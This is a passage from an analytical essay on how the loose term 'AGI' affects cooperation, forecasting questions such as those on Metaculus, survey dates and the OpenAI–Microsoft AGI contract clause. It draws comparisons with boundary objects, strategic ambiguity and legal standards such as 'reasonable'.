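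ARC Prize came close to the mixed arrangement in September, when it published Astra's score under each harness and declined to call the model AGI.

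## How a loose term helps people work together, and when it stops helping

Doctors could treat blood pressure without the word "health", but they would miss it when they asked a government for money or tried to get nurses, engineers and accountants to run a hospital together. Several scholars argue that a loose word can be good for this kind of work because people who want different things can all accept it. The economist Barton Lipman has shown that, under certain assumptions, people who want the same thing never do better with vague words than with the best precise ones, which makes the usefulness of loose words hard to explain. Anyone who wants to keep "AGI" loose therefore has to say which of those assumptions fail for the people who use the term.

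### Trappers, professors and a map of California

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), the best-known account of useful looseness, describes the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 and paid for it because she wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur naturalists cared about conservation and enjoyed the expeditions, the university's administrators wanted prestige, and trappers wanted money for animal skins. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull.

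These people never agreed on what the museum was for. Star and Griesemer argue that they didn't have to, because they shared things that each group could use in its own way. They call these things boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". One example was California. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' maps showed zones of animal and plant life, but both had the same outline, so everybody knew what area the project covered. Another example was a species. No actual thrush matches the description of its species in every detail, but the description was good enough for a collector and a professor to know that they meant the same birds. Star and Griesemer call this kind of object "fairly vague" and think people can adapt it to different places because it is vague.

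Star and Griesemer's list of boundary objects also includes standard forms, which are not vague. Grinnell told collectors exactly how to preserve a specimen and what to record about where and when they caught it. His rules didn't explain the purpose of collecting, so amateurs could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to these standard methods as much as to the boundary objects, so their case is poor evidence that a vague word can hold a project together by itself.

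The historian Ilana Löwy applied the idea to scientific concepts in *The Strength of Loose Concepts*, a 1992 study of immunology. One of her examples was the "self". In the 1940s the Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that the body learns to recognise its own material and attacks everything else. Many immunologists were then chemists who measured how antibodies bind to other molecules, and they had little to discuss with surgeons whose skin grafts kept failing. The "self" gave both groups a common question. Nobody had defined the word exactly, and healthy bodies mostly tolerate food, gut bacteria and unborn children, none of which is straightforwardly self. Löwy thought the looseness helped, because each group could give the word the meaning its own work required.

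However, the immunologists also had experiments whose results didn't depend on what anyone meant by "self". In 1953 Peter Medawar's group in London injected unborn mice with cells from another strain, and many of those mice accepted skin grafts from that strain as adults. A chemist and a surgeon could both see whether a graft had survived. Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, argues that immunologists can work with doctors and public health experts who don't share their concepts because the subject has many sides to study, the researchers hope to treat disease, and there is a clear pathway between the disciplines. She had sketched this explanation in *Immunology and human health* (2022). She doesn't list loose terms, though they could easily help with all three.

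### Goals that everyone can sign

Star and Griesemer's collectors mostly got what they wanted. In an office or a university, people often have to share one budget, and a loose term then also hides conflicts. In 1984 Eric Eisenberg, who studied communication in organisations, argued that such communication shouldn't be judged by its clarity, because people have several goals at once and some of them conflict. He saw three advantages in what he called strategic ambiguity. It lets people unite behind a statement they interpret differently. It makes change easier, since an old goal can take on a new meaning. It also protects people in privileged positions, because listeners who already trust a speaker will interpret an unclear statement in her favour, though this mainly benefits the speaker.

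*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) is a three-year study of a British business school that was trying to "internationalize". The goal had no clear meaning, so each group interpreted it to suit its own interests. The groups never agreed on one interpretation, but they alternated between pressing their own interests and accommodating the school's, and this was enough for them to act together, at least temporarily. *Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* makes a similar case about New Zealand's main science-funding agency, which had to satisfy many groups with competing demands.

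Jarzabkowski and colleagues also mention a less happy example, from Mark Zbaracki's research on "total quality management". The techniques included demanding statistics, but people also used the name as a broad and ambiguous term. This let them call the method a success because one project had worked, while overlooking five that had failed. They later made the term more ambiguous by redefining the techniques without the statistics.

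OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, has similar advantages to the business school's goal. Someone who thought AGI meant very good office software and someone who thought it meant a machine that would outthink the human race could both join the company in good faith. They could work together on better models for years without discovering that they disagreed. But they would discover it when the company had to decide whether a particular model was AGI. The president's trusting listeners and his critics would then understand his "Welcome to the AGI era" quite differently.

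### Why not be precise?

*Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) takes up a question Lipman has been circulating since 1999, and its whole abstract is "I don't know." He asks why we don't define "tall" as over six foot two, or set separate cutoffs for newborn babies and basketball players. In his model, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, they have exactly the same interests, and using words takes no effort. The speaker uses a vague word unpredictably in borderline cases, so the same height sometimes gets one word and sometimes another. The result of this policy is an average of the results of several precise policies, and the best of those must do at least as well as the average.

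A small example shows the size of the loss. Suppose a computer picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a speaker who sees it can say only "low" or "high". A listener then guesses the number, and both want the squared error of the guess to be small.

If they agree to split at 0.5, "low" means the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the best guess is 0.25. When a number is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, guessing the middle gives an average squared error of w²/12. Here that is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, about 0.021, for both "low" and "high".

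Now suppose that the speaker says "low" below 0.4 and "high" above 0.6, but is equally likely to use either word in between. Of the numbers she calls low, 80% are below 0.4, with an average of 0.2, and 20% are in the middle band, with an average of 0.5. The listener's best guess is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, and the best guess for "high" is 0.74. The average squared error is then

1/3 − (0.26² + 0.74²)/2 ≈ 0.026,

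almost a quarter more than before. The extra error comes from numbers near the border. If the number is 0.45, a sharp speaker always leads the listener to guess 0.25, but a blurry one leads him to guess 0.74 half the time.

Suppose instead that no speaker tosses a coin, but half of them always split at 0.4 and half always at 0.6, and the listener can't tell which kind he is hearing. Each speaker is now precise, but the listener is just as uncertain and his error is still 0.026. If the speakers don't agree but each one states her cut-off, the error falls to (0.4³ + 0.6³)/12, or about 0.023. Stating the cut-off therefore removes about half the loss, and agreeing on the best one removes the rest. People who say "AGI" are often like the speakers who don't state their cut-off. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, imagines three people who think they are discussing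 the same thing, when one means a 2025 OpenAI model with some tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain.

In Lipman's example, a driver must collect a stranger, Mr X, at an airport. A friend who knows Mr X's height can describe him with one of two words, and the driver can see only who is taller than whom. If two other people are waiting, picking one of the three at random works a third of the time. The pair does best if the friend uses one word for people above the median height and the other for those below, and the driver approaches the tallest or the shortest person accordingly. That works 58% of the time. But they could also settle into using one word for middling heights and the other for both extremes, which works only 43% of the time. Neither could then do better by changing policy alone, so a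 poor convention can last even among people with the same interests.

Lipman thinks it far-fetched that people have been making a serious mistake by using vague words throughout history, so he concludes that the standard models leave something out. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) suggest one possible omission, that vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. "Around 20 people came", for example, suggests that 20 is likelier than 12, which "between 10 and 30" doesn't. Lipman replies that a speaker could do at least as well by stating her probabilities, unless that is harder than saying "around". He agrees that it is harder in real life and that the models don't capture why.

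### What the model leaves out

Drawing a line takes effort, because somebody has to choose it, write it down and teach it to everyone else. In the example, agreeing on 0.5 reduces the average error by only about 0.005 per message, so it is worthwhile only if people will send many messages or if mistakes are serious. Using words can also take effort, and O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes*, shows that this effort alone can make it better to let one signal cover several situations.

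People also don't know what cases will come up. Lipman points out that contracts contain phrases such as "with all due speed" because the parties fear being bound by wording that doesn't suit circumstances they can't yet imagine. If researchers in 2002 had defined AGI by a list of tasks, they would probably have included household chores, and few would have planned for a system that could write a legal brief but couldn't carry a cup of coffee. The drawback of open wording is that somebody has to interpret it when an unexpected case arises, and by then the parties may want different interpretations.

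The assumption that fails most seriously is that everyone has the same interests. Lipman deliberately excludes conflicts because he wants to explain why friends speak vaguely to one another. Vagueness can still help when interests differ, and some models find that noisy communication can then convey more. If the British business school had defined "internationalize" as recruiting more foreign students, it might have lost the support of staff who wanted research partners abroad. But when interests conflict, a vague word that benefits the speaker may harm the listener. The people who declared total quality management a success did not help those who had to decide whether to adopt it.

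Vague words may also survive without being useful in themselves. In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, O'Connor (2013) simulated players inventing a code. The sender sees one of many states arranged by similarity, such as temperatures, and picks a signal. The receiver picks an action in response, and the closer it is to the right one, the larger the reward for both. They learn by repeating choices that brought rewards. When players learn each state separately, they often fail to develop a successful code. Earlier simulations that had just eight states and rewarded only exact matches ended without one almost 60% of the time.

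O'Connor let her players generalise, so a signal that worked at 30 degrees also became likelier at 29 and 31. Codes then formed quickly, and the signals were vague in a familiar way, each with clear cases and a border region where players used both it and a neighbouring signal. A precise code would have given higher payoffs, but when there were many states and little time, players who generalised did better than players who didn't, with vagueness as a side effect of their faster learning. O'Connor presents this only as a way vagueness could have arisen. Correia and Franke (2017), in *Towards an ecology of vagueness*, go further, with models in which groups who speak vaguely can outcompete groups who speak precisely, under certain conditions.

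Most people must have learned "AGI" from a few clear cases, much as O'Connor's players learn a signal. Deep Blue wasn't AGI, but a machine that could do everything a person does would be, and people label other systems according to which of these they resemble. This is a good way to learn a word, but it doesn't teach the learner where the border is.

### A banner in the 2000s

When "AGI" was first used, conditions were almost ideal for a vague word. Musser calls it "the banner of an iconoclastic community", whose members wanted to build thinking machines when most of their field had given up on the idea. In 2007 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published a collection of the community's work, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Its opening page describes a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". The usual definitions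 no longer include this requirement.

The contributors disagreed about what intelligence is. Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and uses them to choose the best action, which would take unlimited computing power. Pei Wang defined intelligence as adapting to one's environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. By Wang's definition, Hutter's agent isn't intelligent, because it never runs short of resources. If the editors had insisted on one definition, they would probably have lost a contributor and gained very little, since nobody had a machine that came close to meeting either one.

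Lipman's assumptions failed here in ways that favoured a loose word. Agreeing on a precise meaning would have taken a lot of work, and there were hardly any borderline cases for it to settle. The members also had little conflict of interest, because they chiefly wanted one another's company and some respect from everyone else. But they had no equivalent of Grinnell's labels. Each group built its own kind of system and judged it in its own way, so Wang's results couldn't easily add to Hutter's. The shared term brought people to the same workshops but didn't do much to combine their work.

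The word has since spread far beyond that community. In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun traces the whole vocabulary of the AI debate to "50 people" in a subculture based mostly around San Francisco, though the number is clearly not literal. A workshop guest could ask Wang what he meant by intelligence, but a pension fund manager who reads that AGI has arrived usually can't ask what the person announcing it meant, and that person may be selling shares.

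### The argument from distance

Toner and Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, both explain the change by how close machines have come. Toner pictures AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. From far away, the cloud lies in one direction, so its width doesn't matter. Irving compares it to driving to the Bay Area. The directions from New York to San Francisco and San Jose differ by less than one degree, so two travellers can share a car for days without deciding which city they are going to. When they reach Fremont, on the east side of the bay, one needs to turn north-west and the other south.

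The argument runs roughly like this:

1. While machines were far from everything that people called AGI, the rival targets lay in about the same direction.
2. People used the word mainly to point in that direction, so they didn't need to say which target they meant.
3. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others.
4. So the targets now lie in different directions, and the word no longer tells a listener where the speaker is pointing.

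Likewise, in the two-word example, the vagueness between 0.4 and 0.6 does no harm if no number falls there, because speakers then agree on which word to use for each number. In the 2000s, all existing programs were near 0 and everyone's idea of AGI was near 1, but Astra falls in the middle.

Toner adds a reason why the middle is so wide. If AI had progressed from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level, systems might have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Because AI's abilities are uneven, systems may meet them years apart. She notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She concludes that the term has expired, perhaps as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but not human-level in most ways. She recommends naming specific milestones instead.

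Irving warns against a different inference, that because people are confused now, the idea was always incoherent. A traveller heading for the Bay Area may be unsure whether reaching Fremont counts as arriving, but that doesn't mean the Bay Area doesn't exist or that he had no destination when he was driving through Nebraska. If we should expect more confusion as we get close to a cluster of targets, that confusion isn't evidence that the cluster never existed. Toner doesn't make this mistake, since she says the term "had a good run". She and Irving can both be right, because an idea can be coherent even if the word for it is a bad guide once we get close.

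The weakest premise is that the different definitions of AGI once called for research in about the same direction. Wang and Hutter were already aiming at different goals in 2007. By the standard of learning efficiency that Chollet proposed in 2019, a company could work for years toward systems that do economically valuable work without getting any closer to AGI. The definitions all clearly excluded programs that could do only one job. That made "AGI" a useful term while nearly all AI was narrow, but it doesn't show that the definitions were similar.

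Some people take the argument further, as in the forum post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*. A commenter joked that, by the same logic, the second coming must be near, because people disagree heavily about what it will look like. The objection is fair, because constant disagreement isn't evidence that AGI is near. A rise in disagreement could be, but only if we wouldn't have expected it anyway. We would have, because far more people have begun to use the term since 2022, and some of them make money from how others understand it.

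Disagreement over whether systems count as AGI may fade once they meet all the main definitions, and the term may then become useful again. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still find the phrase useful because a few decades hardly matter from two centuries away. Toner predicts that in ten years, talk of when we'll reach AGI will seem misguided because everyone will see that it was never a single milestone. She could be right about that, and people could still speak of the years when AGI arrived, since the Industrial Revolution wasn't a single milestone either.

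Toner makes an exception for "AGI-pilled", slang for people who expect AI to become extremely capable soon and to matter enormously. The term describes an attitude, which people can recognise without knowing where AGI begins.

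## Forecasts and contracts that turn on the word AGI

A forecaster predicting when AGI will arrive has to commit to a date, and a company that has promised to share its technology until AGI arrives has to know when it can stop. In both cases somebody must eventually say whether AGI has arrived, yes or no, and people have tried several ways of deciding this despite the vagueness of the word.

### Four tests and a model Ferrari

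Forecasters improve by checking their scores. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If you gave rain a 70% chance, you score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rained and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stayed dry. This works for rain because a gauge at the airport shows whether it rained. For AGI, somebody has to write resolution criteria, the rule that judges will later apply to the question. Without them, a person who gave AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2026 and a person who gave it 5% could both claim success, the first by citing Brockman and the second by citing ARC Prize.

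The best-known attempt is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, on a forecasting site that anyone can join. Its author admitted that AGI is hard to define precisely and substituted four tests. A single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was on offer for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation
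- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which you need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

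The system also has to be "unified", so four separate programs joined together would not qualify. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example. Metaculus later removed the word AGI from the title, and the question is now about the first "weakly general AI system".

A second Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", has harder criteria. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which gives the criteria in full. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation that includes pictures and sound, while judges try to identify it as an AI. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions. It must also average 90% on exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject, and get at least 90% of a set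 of interview-level programming problems right with its first-choice answer.

Either question can resolve when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that they have one. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. So even these criteria can depend on three people's judgement, though on a much narrower question than "is it AGI?"

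On 26 October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. In June the medians had been 23 June 2028 and February 2033, and in copies from July they were August 2028 and October 2032.

The median forecast for the weak question has swung over a longer period. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had been 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about a year before the report, and was now January 2026. Between the first two of those forecasts, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave it as 2036. January 2026 then passed without anyone accepting that a system had met the tests. Since the four tests stayed essentially the same, the swings reflect changes in forecasters' views about machines, or about how strictly the judges will apply the tests, rather than changes in what they mean by AGI. Keeping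 the meaning stable in this way is the main benefit of a fixed rule.

In October, forecasters on the weak question also gave about one chance in four that somebody had already announced a qualifying system. Metaculus shows the middle half of each forecast as a range, and this one began on 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. The date can be in the past because the question resolves to the day a system was first made public, even if the judges accept it much later. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date, but the others reflected doubt about whether existing systems meet the criteria, which is the kind of doubt criteria are supposed to remove.

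### How far the wording moves the date

Predicted dates for something like AGI span almost ninety years. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

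| Who forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes the four "weakly general" tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes the four harder tests | November 2030 |
| AI researchers, edition of the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
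| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

When forecasts for two events differ, it helps to ask whether one event requires the other, to tell whether the difference comes from the events or from the framing. You can't finish a marathon without having run ten miles, so a sensible forecaster never expects the finish first. If a group of forecasts puts an event before one it requires, the wording or the choice of forecasters is responsible.

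The Metaculus questions are about different events, and the harder event sensibly has the later date. A machine that can build a model car and withstand two hours of hostile questioning is harder to make than one that can chat and play an old video game. The gap between Metaculus and AI Impacts also comes partly from a difference in events, since a machine could pass all eight tests and still be unable to fix a leaking roof. But the forecasters differ too, because Metaculus users choose to answer such questions, and the table can't show how much of the gap comes from that.

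The 69-year gap between the researchers' forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) comes mostly from how the questions were framed. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation almost immediately. AI Impacts asked different people about tasks and about occupations, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. A job may involve more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades. AI Impacts told people to set aside jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers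 would adopt.

AI Impacts found another framing effect in the same surveys. It asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates.

The change from 2047 to 2042 has a different explanation, because both dates are forecasts for the same event. Either researchers came to expect faster progress, or the researchers who replied were more optimistic to begin with.

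The Forecasting Research Institute's date is the strangest. Its definition leaves out plumbing, nursing and other physical work, which the AI Impacts question includes. Machines that could do every task better than human workers would presumably already beat professionals at desk jobs, so the institute's event should come first. Yet its experts put it eight years later than the newest AI Impacts figure. Some readers may take "better than human workers" to mean better than an average worker, whereas the institute's definition specifies the 90th percentile, which could explain part of the gap. The rest must come from who answered and how the institute asked.

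The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050 under that condition, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, though this is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. Without the condition, the median would be later than 2050, which readers who saw only the headline number would have missed.

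### One forecaster, two headlines

Even a single forecaster with perfectly stable opinions can seem to disagree with herself. Suppose she considers three definitions of AGI and gives an easy one a 90% chance by 2030, a middling one 50% and a strict one 10%. A journalist writes only that she expects AGI by 2030 with some probability, and readers supply the definition. If their expectations put a weight of 0.5 on the easy definition, 0.3 on the middling one and 0.2 on the strict one, what they hear is

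0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%.

Readers who weight the same definitions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 hear

0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 38%.

The first group hears that AGI is likely and the second that it is unlikely. If the public shifted from the second set of weights to the first, perhaps because companies kept using the easy definition, her forecast would seem to rise by 24 points even though neither her views nor the machines had changed.

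Forecasters who disagree can also appear to agree. Suppose a second forecaster gives the three definitions 70%, 60% and 45%. The first group of readers interprets his forecast as 35% + 18% + 9% = 62% too, so they think the two forecasters agree. But he considers the strict kind of AGI more than four times as likely as she does, and if that is the dangerous kind, their disagreement about it is the one that matters.

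We also can't calculate a Brier score for the 62%, because it isn't her probability of any event. It mixes her beliefs about machines with her readers' beliefs about the meaning of "AGI". If machines meet the easy and middling definitions by 2030 but not the strict one, her three forecasts score 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01. There is no single outcome to compare with the 62%.

### Clean questions and the ones people care about

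Resolution criteria solve this problem but create another. A question resolves cleanly if independent judges would agree on the result, and it is worth asking if the result would change what somebody does. The easiest way to make a question resolve more cleanly is to replace what people care about with something that usually accompanies it, but this works only while the two continue to occur together.

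Winograd schemas are a good example. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", it refers to the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs because he thought a machine would need common sense to answer them. By 2019 several language models, after training on similar sentences, got more than 90% right, but they still made elementary mistakes about everyday objects. Gary Marcus later co-wrote a history of the test, "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

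It was reasonable to hope that the Metaculus question's four very different tests would be harder to defeat than one. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten described meeting all four as easier than being fully human-level, but as still requiring "some kind of impressive general intelligence". In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, claimed that machines had already met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only Montezuma's Revenge. The Winograd claim is generous, since GPT-3 scored slightly under 90% on the original schemas and under 80% on a harder set in OpenAI's own tests. The question also requires a single model to pass all four tests, and he named a different model for each of the three.

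But if he is roughly right, the criteria no longer track what they were meant to measure. Hardly anyone took GPT-4's SAT score as a sign that AI was three-quarters of the way to AGI. The remaining test may also take a while to pass because no company earns much by teaching its best model to play a video game from 1984.

Criteria can also keep a system from qualifying for reasons unrelated to its abilities. No outsider can count the SAT papers in a company's training data, so the judges would have to take the developers' word for the number. The exam questions in the harder Metaculus test contain errors. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below the required 75% because the answer key was wrong.

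Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* instead resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable applying the name AGI to the system that meets Metaculus's strong AGI criteria. With only seven traders, the market put the chance that those criteria are too weak at 76%. This question is closer to what many people want to know, but bettors have to predict how the creator will feel. Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that it was AGI, and the answer was no. There was little doubt about how to resolve that question, but it concerned a company's choice of words.

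Forecasting questions that look exact can also depend on vague words. Metaculus users expect that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by about 7.4% a year and 39.7% of Americans will have jobs. Growth and employment are easy to measure, but the answers depend on which definition of AGI sets the start of the five years. The economy might look much as it does now five years after a system passes an exam and finishes a video game, while 39.7% might seem far too high five years after machines can do every job.

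### Microsoft's licence until AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar bet with much more money. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and the clause let it sell earlier products without selling AGI.

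The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does, except that it requires "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". A collection of specialised programs might together qualify under the charter, but the contract seems to require one program that does all the work. OpenAI's announcement of the deal described AGI differently, as a system that masters more fields than any one person and combines the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could do most paid work without meeting that description.

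Reports differ on why Microsoft agreed to the clause. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. The two accounts could describe different executives. Either way, the looseness of the term helped the two sides sign because neither expected to need the definition soon, much as it had helped Goertzel and Pennachin fill their book.

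In 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore end its largest investor's licence by announcing that it had met a definition with no agreed test.

OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI when they renegotiated in 2023. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Landymore calls this "sufficient AGI" and gives the figure as roughly $92 billion. That matches a Microsoft memo of January 2023, which came up at the Musk trial. California Insider reported that the memo set a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment, and that the target would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from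 2025 until Microsoft had received it. If the test for AGI followed this target, the 20% growth alone would have doubled the threshold in under four years, and AGI would have become harder to reach each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

A profit figure looks much more exact than "most economically valuable work", but reports differ on what the systems had to do. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, they had to generate the money. An accountant could check that, and since OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, Microsoft would have been safe for years. In Landymore's account, the systems only had to be capable of generating the money. The dollar figure would then lose most of its precision, because somebody would have to forecast a product's future profits and the parties would again be arguing about a judgement.

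By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, and its executives discussed doing so based on a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim such a milestone for itself. Microsoft could have sued over a declaration it thought dishonest, but that might have taken years. It had better leverage in the meantime, because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure and stood to lose about $20 billion in funding without it. Microsoft wanted access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI.

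Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and, if it came before the end of 2030, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. One provision used a measurable quantity instead of the panel's verdict. OpenAI explained that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it, thresholds for computing power would apply to Microsoft's models.

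The announcement didn't name the experts or say how the companies would choose them. When a buyer and seller disagree about a company's accounts, they often let an independent accountant decide, and it doesn't matter much which one because accountants share standards. AI experts don't share a standard for AGI, so the choice of panel matters more. A panel that included Chollet would look for efficient learning, while one that included Huang might accept examination results. Unless the contract gave the panel more guidance than the charter's wording, the companies would in effect have chosen the definition when they chose the members.

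In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced both with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total that GeekWire, citing The Information, gives as $38 billion. Microsoft (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and GeekWire reported that the companies had removed it. As a result, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era in September without starting a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder.

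### What courts do with "reasonable"

Contracts often contain vague terms, so vagueness alone doesn't rule a term out. When a contract gives no delivery date, American law requires delivery within a "reasonable" time, and courts work out what that means for goods as different as fresh fish and furniture.

Vague legal standards can work partly because the people they bind don't get to decide what they mean. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own judgement and shouldn't have to pay for not being very clever. The court replied that such a standard would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and asked what a man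 of ordinary prudence would have done. OpenAI's 2023 terms were like the standard the man wanted, because they let its own board judge whether it had reached AGI. The 2025 terms corrected this by requiring an independent panel to verify that judgement.

The panel couldn't have supplied the other things that make "reasonable" workable. Jurors have spent their lives among prudent and careless people, merchants know what is normal in their trade, and lawyers can look up thousands of earlier decisions. Nobody has experience of ordinary AGI, and the panel would have had no precedents for its one decision. Courts can also apply reasonableness piecemeal. They can award more or less in damages, or accept one delay and not another. Under the AGI clause, a single answer would have changed many things at once.

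A closer comparison is the "material adverse effect" in company takeovers, which is also an all-or-nothing term with billions of dollars at stake. A buyer can usually withdraw if the target suffers a severe enough setback before the sale is complete, but contracts seldom say how severe. Judges in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, made the term usable by requiring a serious loss of earning power that would last for years. This standard was so strict that no buyer met it there until 2018, when a court let the German company Fresenius abandon its purchase of Akorn, a maker of generic drugs whose business had collapsed. So a vague trigger can work even for a huge one-off decision. But the judges knew the term's purpose, which was to protect the buyer from ending up with a very different company than it had agreed to buy, and they could measure the damage by profits.

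The AGI clause also had a purpose, to keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands, and a judge might have used that purpose in the same way. She could have asked whether a system was powerful enough that OpenAI's nonprofit ought to control it, whatever its benchmark score. The profit test made that harder, because how much profit a system can make for investors isn't a good sign of whether it is too dangerous or too important to license.

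OpenAI never invoked the clause, so we don't know whether a court could have applied it. Nor is it clear that vagueness alone ended it. By April, OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in it, and both sides had other reasons to simplify their deal. But the word caused problems even though no one enforced the clause, because each side had to bargain under the threat of an announcement it couldn't predict or couldn't justify.

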